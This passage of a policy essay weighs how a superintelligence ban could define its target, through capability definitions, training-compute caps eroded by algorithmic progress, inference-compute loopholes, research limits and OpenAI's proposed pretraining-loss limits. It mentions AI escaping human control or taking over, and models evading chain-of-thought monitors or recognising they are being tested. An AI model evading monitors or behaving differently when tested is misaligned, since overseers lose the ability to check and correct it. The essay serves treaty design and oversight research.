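Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They wrote that a system fails to reach a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, yet they expected the pass mark to be very high but probably not 100%. Under a ban, a defence lawyer could cite the first statement to argue that a model falls short of the forbidden level, and a prosecutor could cite the second to argue that a model can fail some tasks and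 still reach it. They also wanted a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. That is sensible in research, but in criminal law it could make a legal model illegal within months.

They also did not settle whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If tools are allowed, each new model makes those people more capable, so the threshold for superintelligence rises as AI improves.

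Later work has criticised the grid on points that matter for a ban. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel found the choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude and proposed five degrees of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, so the percentiles have little data behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels. It also finds that choosing the benchmarks and certifying the results remain tied to the institution that wrote the grid, which would itself be subject to a ban.

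### "A Definition of AGI" and its scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Its scoring system has ten domains worth 10% each, derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities worth a few points each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

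| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

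The scale is much more precise than Bostrom's sentence, but it does not extend to superintelligence. The mathematics domain allots two points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 scored all ten. A model that proved theorems no person has proved could not score higher. For superintelligence itself, Hendrycks and colleagues restate Bostrom's definition.

The total also depends on how the points are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets very high scores in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly criticizes equal weights and adds that a single round of testing is not enough. If graders multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would score zero overall, because it scored zero on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues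 concede much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and expect different graders to arrive at different totals. Legislators could fix the weights and appoint the graders, but they would still need a reason for the pass mark, and nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular score.

### A thousandfold larger yardstick

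Good, Bostrom, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the grid all compare AI with people. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes a 2007 exchange in which John McCarthy, a founder of the field, answered "Not yet" when asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that same year. Their score averages how well a system does over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

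score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × (the system's average reward on the task)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The definition is exact and does not refer to humans. But no program can work out K for every task, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system, and Legg and Hutter's formula includes no threshold for a dangerous score.

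Legg and Hutter also co-wrote a more recent Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Legg-Hutter score as a guiding idea but sets its threshold by comparison with people. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Better technology lets people do more, and in the extreme they could always match a superintelligence by building one first, so the paper holds the human side of the comparison constant. The superintelligence must do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

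A treaty could copy the 2026 definition's clever approach of fixing the technology at 2010. But that definition sets a higher threshold than DeepMind's 2023 grid, which called a general system superintelligent if it outperformed every individual. Genewein and colleagues chose the high threshold to keep a discussion of the distant future simple, and they say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. A ban that used their main definition would allow a system equal to a few thousand of the world's best scientists.

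Some definitions of superintelligence count millions of copies working together as one system, but most others leave this unclear. The difference matters because a developer can multiply copies without further training. A single copy might be no better than a good engineer, while a million could outwork a whole industry. Any verbal definition in a ban has to state whether testers judge one copy or as many as the owner could run.

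### The models of late 2026

Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. It had also constructed a blow-up proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow and moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count even as AGI.

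Some of the gaps are in ordinary tasks. GPT-5 scored zero on phonetic tasks, such as deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and on remembering the next day what a user had told it. Newer models have probably closed some of these gaps, but published scores lag behind. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

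As a simplified example, an AI model in late 2026 might prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove and do well at everything else, except that it remembers nothing from earlier conversations.

| Definition | Compared with | Over which tasks | Ability that counts | Is the model superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | the cleverest person | all intellectual activities | potential | no, because people remember better |
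| Bostrom | "humans", unspecified | virtually all domains of interest | performance, shown or possible | disputed |
| Morris and colleagues | every adult with the skill | most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | potential, shown in tests | no in general, yes within mathematics |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult (for AGI) | ten domains | underlying abilities, without aids | at most 90%, so not even AGI |
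| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts over ten years | virtually all tasks | reliable performance, including by many copies | no |

Suppose the owner gives the model a text file where it writes notes at the end of each conversation and reads them at the start of the next. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so by their standard the model has largely made up its deficit if the notes work. Hendrycks and colleagues would still give it zero for memory storage, because they test for the underlying ability and treat long inputs and outside searches as "contortions" that hide a weakness. Their approach suits a scientist who wants to know how a mind works, but the purpose of a ban is to prevent dangerous results. A model that can break into a power grid is just as dangerous if it needs notes to do it. A legal definition should therefore be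 based on what a system can do with any tools its owner could easily attach.

More worryingly, the model would not count as superintelligent under most of these definitions, and might not under Bostrom's. If it can also do AI research better than people, it could start Good's intelligence explosion while remaining legal. Requiring breadth exempts harmless specialists such as AlphaFold, but also a dangerous system with one obvious weakness.

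### Can a ban rest on a term nobody can define?

Opponents of a ban often argue that governments cannot forbid something nobody can define, and people do disagree about definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as telling an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, in which AGI arrived.

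In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams, an investor who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, takes the objection further. He argues that fears of superintelligence rest on intuitions about a word with no technical meaning, and that computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem needs, is a sounder basis for judging what AI can do. Complexity theory does set limits that no machine can escape, but an AI would not need to solve intractable problems to outwit a government. It would only need to plan better than the officials, which complexity theory does not rule out.

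A more practical version of the objection is that a vaguely worded ban would leave loopholes. In *the problem with defining an agi*, a lawyer compares such a ban to tax law, where big companies pay for structures that legally achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. A country can tolerate that in its tax system, but not in a ban meant to prevent extinction. The lawyer proposes a precise threshold, with penalties too large for companies to write off as a business cost.

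American judges can strike down a criminal statute as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves prosecutors to decide what it covers. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that carry "a serious potential risk" of injury, largely because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical version of the crime. The Court added that laws about the risk of what a defendant actually did were usually acceptable. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it had upheld criminal penalties under competition law even though businessmen had to guess what a jury would find unreasonable.

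By that standard, a ban on systems that exceed human ability might survive if the prosecution relied on test results from an actual model. A ban on systems that "could" cause a catastrophe would be less likely to survive, since the jury would have to imagine the catastrophe. Congress could help by punishing only those who know what their system can do, and by letting developers ask a regulator for a binding answer before they start training.

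Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is among those who reply that the law often uses categories that need expert judgement. Courts decide whether a defendant was insane or a surgeon negligent, and nobody proposes legalising malpractice because its definition is imprecise. A term can also have clear cases without a sharp boundary. These points are correct, but no expert has examined a superintelligence, whereas psychiatrists have examined many thousands of patients. Many of the people who know most about the leading models also work for the companies that a court would be judging.

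Yampolskiy and others add that anyone who demands proof would get it too late to enforce a ban, because the only conclusive evidence that a system outclasses humanity would be the system doing so. I think this is the stronger of the two replies, but it creates a problem for supporters of a ban defined in words. If proof comes too late, "superintelligence" cannot be what triggers enforcement, because inspectors need something they can observe earlier. The term can still state what the ban is for, and so guide whoever sets the numerical thresholds or deals with a method that nobody foresaw.

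Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the Sanders and Casar bill goes too far because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but more exact wording would not win him over.

### Defining by effect or by ability

The takeover clause in the Sanders and Casar bill covers systems based on what they could do to the world. A draft treaty published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses that test alone. Its *Article II* defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This wording ties the definition directly to the danger. It covers any system that could destroy humanity, even one that is weak at rhyming or remembering,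 and plainly excludes a superhuman chess program.

Definitions by effect are hard to apply because an effect depends on the world as well as on the system. A model that could start an unstoppable epidemic this year might be unable to do so after governments have stockpiled better vaccines, so it would become legal without changing. The same model might qualify as superintelligent with a bank account and an internet connection but not on an isolated computer. If prosecutors wait for the effect to happen, it will be too late to hold a trial. Definitions by ability are easier to test, one ability at a time, but a system that is strong in some abilities and weak in others could escape them.

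The draft treaty deals with the problem of proof by presuming that unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence. The catastrophic definition then explains why crossing those limits is so serious.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would instead put the burden of proof on developers. He debated a ban with the policy analyst Dean Ball in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to one summary, *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Tegmark's safety standards would not have to define superintelligence. A developer would have to show that its system will not teach terrorists to make bioweapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control.

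Tegmark's approach shifts the burden of uncertainty from the public to the developer. If nobody knows how to show that a system cannot overthrow a government, nobody gets permission to build it, and the standard works as a ban until someone does. But someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate demonstration and which systems need one. Software such as a spreadsheet should not, so even this approach needs a threshold below which developers are exempt.

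### The changing meaning of the word

The names for advanced AI had no settled meaning before any legislator used them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI, one of which requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Most other writers would call that superintelligence. At the other extreme, Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" on their grid. A treaty that banned "AGI" without defining it could therefore be read as covering a chatbot from 2023 or only systems that no one has built yet. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI by profit.

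"Superintelligence" has also become a name for a product. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites press reports from June 2025 that Meta was creating a laboratory to pursue it. In September 2026, the month Sanders and Casar announced their bill, President Trump said that official US documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already meant hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Trump repeated the plan a week later while backing self-regulation by the industry and promising to keep America's lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

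If "superintelligence" came to mean any AI, many people would think that a campaign to ban it aimed to ban even spellcheckers. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states read a treaty's terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A government that wanted to keep a forbidden project could therefore argue that a word it now uses for all AI cannot have been meant as a prohibition. The argument would probably fail, since the convention also respects any special meaning that the parties intended, but it could take up months while the project continued. Drafters can prevent this by defining the term in the treaty itself, or by choosing one too dull for companies to use in marketing.

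## How well training compute tracks capability

Governments can agree on a cap on training compute, measured in FLOP, without agreeing on what "superintelligence" means. The cap is useful only if, for as long as the treaty lasts, models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute tracks capability fairly well among models built with the same methods at about the same time, but much less well among models built a few years apart, and a ban might have to last for decades.

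### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds in 2024, when governments were writing their first ones. Their case rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add training compute. They argued that compute can be counted in advance and checked by outsiders, and that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it normally ends up with a weaker model. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford such large runs. This advantage shrinks under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would cover many more developers.

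Heim and Koessler knew that better methods would weaken any fixed threshold, but they expected this to happen gradually. Much of the later debate is about whether they were right.

Cohere, a company that builds language models, argued the opposite that July in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers. Doctors treat low birth weight as a warning sign because it has a direct, well-documented link to harm. Cohere argued that compute has no such link, because cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new model designs can all raise capability without extra compute. Its most striking example was Falcon 180B, which performed worse than Llama 3 8B despite having 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion.

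The example is weaker than it looks, because Cohere counted parameters, and a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a much larger one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does support Cohere on the order of the two models. It lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150, Llama 3 8B scores 117 and Falcon 180B scores 111, though the margins of error for the latter two overlap.

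The same list allows a fairer test within each family of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so the bigger ones generally took more compute.

| Family and release date | 7–8 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33–34 billion | 65–70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 91 | 96 | 106 | 109 | – |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 94 | 103 | 103 | 114 | – |
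| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 115 | – | – | 125 | 128 |

Along each row, the score rises with size at almost every step, as Heim and Koessler would predict. Down the first column, models of about the same size gained 24 points in seventeen months. The smallest model of July 2024 scores roughly the same as the largest of July 2023. Some of that gain came from training on more text, which takes more compute, and some came from better methods. The treaty's drafters need to know how much came from better methods, but a table like this can't separate the two.

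Parts of both positions are now out of date. Cohere complained that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds of the time, but MIRI counted about 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, which is all that the scaling laws described. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A cap that counted only pretraining would miss the compute behind much of that gain.

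### Measuring algorithmic progress

To measure how much training compute better methods save, researchers have to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. A benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be useless by 2025 because every new model scores nearly 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal and close to 100% when its capability is far higher. Fitting this rule to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put every model on a single scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

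They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of everything else, including the algorithms and the data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three Llama families, for the same reason that the rows of the table above are informative: within a family only the scale changes. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants to stay at the same capability can therefore divide the training compute each year by

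e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP one year would take about 10^24 the next.

The sixfold figure is shaky, mostly because k comes from only twelve models. The first LLaMA family alone gives a yearly gain of 5 times, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. When they counted only the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9.

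Their numbers also give some support to compute thresholds. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, with about 0.30 of that from better methods. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training runs that grew about 4.5 times larger each year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported. Up to 2025, then, nearly half of the progress still came from bigger runs, which a cap would stop.

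An experiment gives a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each to represent every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

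Part of the gap between 1.9 and 6 is easy to explain. Patel and Han could use only public recipes, left out post-training, and tested their models on relatively easy questions. Their runs were also a hundred thousand times smaller than a cap of 10^24 would allow, and scale may matter a great deal. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Davidson thought such effects would only slightly slow down AI that improves itself. They matter more for a treaty, because the cap stays fixed while the estimates come from ever larger runs. If many methods help only at large scale, a low cap weakens more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate is the same at every scale,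 and said they lacked the data to test this.

### Anthropic's disclosure

These estimates rest on partly guessed figures, since the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic disclosed some of this information in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in reply to OpenAI's proposal to pace development by that measure. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that a developer might even stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments,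 artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 alone could miss strong models, and repeated Anthropic's call to lower it to 10^25. His disclosure is more credible because he also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, and that publishing the figures hurts the company competitively.

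Well-informed people had assumed much higher numbers. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models were in fact trained with less than ten times the threshold.

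People on the discussion site LessWrong began arguing within a day about what the disclosure means for a treaty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. The post used the example of Plan A, a proposed agreement under which companies would publish their algorithmic advances. The reasoning behind Plan A was that publication is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit the advances. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected under Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

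Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Methods discovered since then might cut the compute needed to match it to about 10^26 FLOP, but matching its successors would take more. On this view, whether the news is bad for treaties depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

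Nesov reads the wording correctly, since Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. But a factor of three equals about seven months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, so even if Nesov is right about Fable, the treaty gains little time. The disclosure also covers only one company. McCandlish could not see other developers' data, and less efficient rivals may need several times as much compute for the same result. That should not reassure a treaty's drafters much, because a government that wanted to cheat would try to obtain the best methods available.

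### How quickly a cap loses its force

The time it takes for better methods to undo a cap follows from two numbers, the ratio between today's runs and the cap, and the yearly gain in efficiency:

years = log(today's run ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

A present-day training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much compute as a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run at the cap will produce an equally capable model in about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6). A treaty signed in December 2026 with that cap would allow anyone to match today's 10^26 FLOP models by the summer of 2029. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 models.

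| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the figure | Cap of 10^24 matches today's 10^26 after | Cap of 10^25 matches it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, very small runs | about 7 years | about 3.6 years |
| 4 times | Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
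| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

A cap ten times lower holds for twice as long, so the low starting point in MIRI's draft helps considerably. The time also depends on where the danger begins. Someone who thinks that today's models are tolerable, and that the danger begins at the capability 10^28 FLOP would produce with present methods, can expect a cap of 10^24 FLOP to hold for about five years at the sixfold rate.

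The calculation mainly assumes that research continues as before. The sixfold gain came from an industry in which thousands of people compete to find better methods and test them on huge numbers of chips. A ban that closed the frontier laboratories would remove much of the funding and most of the incentive for this work. It would also stop researchers from testing methods whose benefits appear only in very large runs. Capping the size of each run while leaving the laboratories open might instead speed up the gains, because efficiency would become the only way left to compete.

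The rate may also have changed since Ho and colleagues collected their data in 2025. METR calculated that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, according to 机器之心, although scores on the capability index did not speed up by that much. If AI now does a growing share of the research, past rates may be a poor guide to future ones even if the law doesn't change.

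Secrecy, however, offers some protection that the table leaves out. The table assumes that whoever trains at 10^24 FLOP in 2029 knows that year's best methods. Companies guard their methods, so an outsider would be some way behind, though a laboratory that already has them would not. A treaty like Plan A, which would make every advance public, would trade this protection for openness.

### Replacing training with inference

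The table leaves out one way around a training cap, which is to spend more compute on running the model. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a very large increase in inference compute can make up for a large cut in training compute. The compute per answer usually has to rise by a larger factor than training compute falls, so the trade is a poor one for a chatbot with millions of users but better for someone with one valuable question. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed for the purpose.

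They found that extra compute at run time can replace the most training compute in mathematics and programming. This is a problem for a ban, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming, and MIRI chose its low limits to stop AI from automating that research. A government with many chips could run a legal model to look for better training methods, spending more than any ordinary customer would.

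Newer models may have widened this gap. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. One benefits from extra inference compute only up to the most it used on any single task in training, while the other, more recent kind keeps improving well beyond that point. Tillman expects companies to get better at building the second kind. Training compute is then an even poorer guide to the best a model can do, because its ability depends on how much its owner is willing to spend on inference.

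Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators include inference when they calculate compute thresholds. An estimate of likely use might be good enough for a law about risk assessments. Under a ban, though, it must be clear whether a training run is legal before it starts, when nobody knows how much compute a future owner will use to run the model. It is more practical to limit how many chips anyone may use outside monitored facilities, because a hidden cluster of 15 chips can't do enormous amounts of training or inference. MIRI's draft already includes such a limit for other reasons.

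### Lowering the cap on a schedule

If methods improve sixfold a year, the treaty could cut its cap sixfold a year. Cohere recommended similar moving thresholds in 2024. Writing the schedule into the treaty would also have a legal advantage. The cap would keep falling unless both governments agreed to stop it, so the veto that would probably freeze the limits in MIRI's draft would protect the treaty instead.

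A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, 2.8 × 10^22 after two and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. That last figure is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report, and a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could reach it in under four days at full speed. To enforce the schedule, inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips until they reached ordinary office equipment. Long before then, the cap would also forbid a great deal of harmless scientific work. A schedule therefore works for only a few years, after which the limit on chips no longer prevents banned training runs, even if the FLOP cap is still set at the right level.

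The drafters would also have to guess how fast methods will improve. If the cap fell sixfold a year while methods improved twentyfold, then after two years developers could legally train a model that would have needed 11 times the original cap at signing. If methods improved only fourfold a year, the cap would be more than twice as strict as intended, and governments would have some reason to complain. Heim and Koessler list other reasons why a threshold might need to rise. Experience may show that models of a given size are safe, or society may get better at defending itself. Those reasons suit a reporting requirement better than a ban on something that could be fatal the first time.

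### Restricting research on efficiency

The treaty could instead slow the improvement of methods, as MIRI's draft tries to do in its article on research. Finding better methods takes both people and chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. METR had attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the company had a strong incentive to buy more research compute at the same time, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If so, restricting research compute would have more effect than one would expect from METR's figure.

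*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a rule. AI companies would publish how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15% of compute would go to research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's sample disclosure, a company starts at 64%. Under Tadepalli's equation, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of progress if the amount of labour stayed the same. Applied to the sixfold rate, that slowdown would make a 10^24 cap last nearly five years instead of 2.6. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

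A research limit is harder to define than a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety, and they accept that its boundary will be fuzzy. They would treat doubtful cases as restricted and activities that use little compute as negligible.

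Patel and Han's experiment suggests a weakness in that last choice. A single A100 chip performs 10^19 FLOP in about nine hours at full speed, so a small laboratory could repeat their largest runs without anybody noticing. Most of the gains they measured also came from better data, and an official looking for forbidden AI research might not recognise it in a project to clean up web pages. In the limit's defence, methods that work at 10^19 FLOP may not work at 10^24, and somebody still has to test them there. A research limit can therefore slow progress considerably, but it would leave untouched some of the research that needs the least compute.

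### Using compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a first filter, which picks out models whose treatment is then decided by tests of the finished model. McCandlish similarly held in 2026 that regulators should look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. In a treaty, the filter could be a low compute threshold above which training requires permission, while the prohibition itself would depend on capability.

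Under this arrangement, a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold faces only some delay and paperwork, so drafters can set the threshold much lower than an outright cap. Heim and Koessler also allow precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them once a model proves safe. A ban could combine this principle with Tegmark's burden of proof by forbidding every run above the threshold until the developer shows that the system is acceptable, as developers of weather models would be able to do.

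Better methods weaken a filter at the same rate as a cap, but a filter stays useful for longer because it starts lower. If methods improve sixfold a year, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP could match today's 10^24 FLOP models in about 2.6 years and today's 10^26 FLOP models in about five. Above the filter, the ban depends on whether testers can find out what a model can do.

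## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

Between pretraining and post-training, a developer can measure very precisely how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on AI development based on this measurement, called the pretraining loss. Such a limit would avoid a serious weakness of compute caps, which allow more capable models as training methods improve. A better pretraining method lowers the loss, which brings the developer closer to the limit.

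### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text and averages the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

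A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Testers use held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because it might have memorised its training text.

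In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining trains a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI only use the intelligence that pretraining produces. Developers therefore need to track how good the compressors are getting.

### OpenAI's curve and the "common limits"

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. According to Faisal, Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge at losses below 0.8.

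He expects more of them between about 0.68 and 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces the central paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He expects chain-of-thought monitors to work less well on stronger models, and expects those models to recognise more often that someone is testing them.

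Pachocki says he does not know what the new capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. The same is true of 10^24 FLOP, but MIRI chose that figure to leave a wide safety margin, while 0.70 is just ahead of OpenAI's best model.

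### How soon developers would reach it

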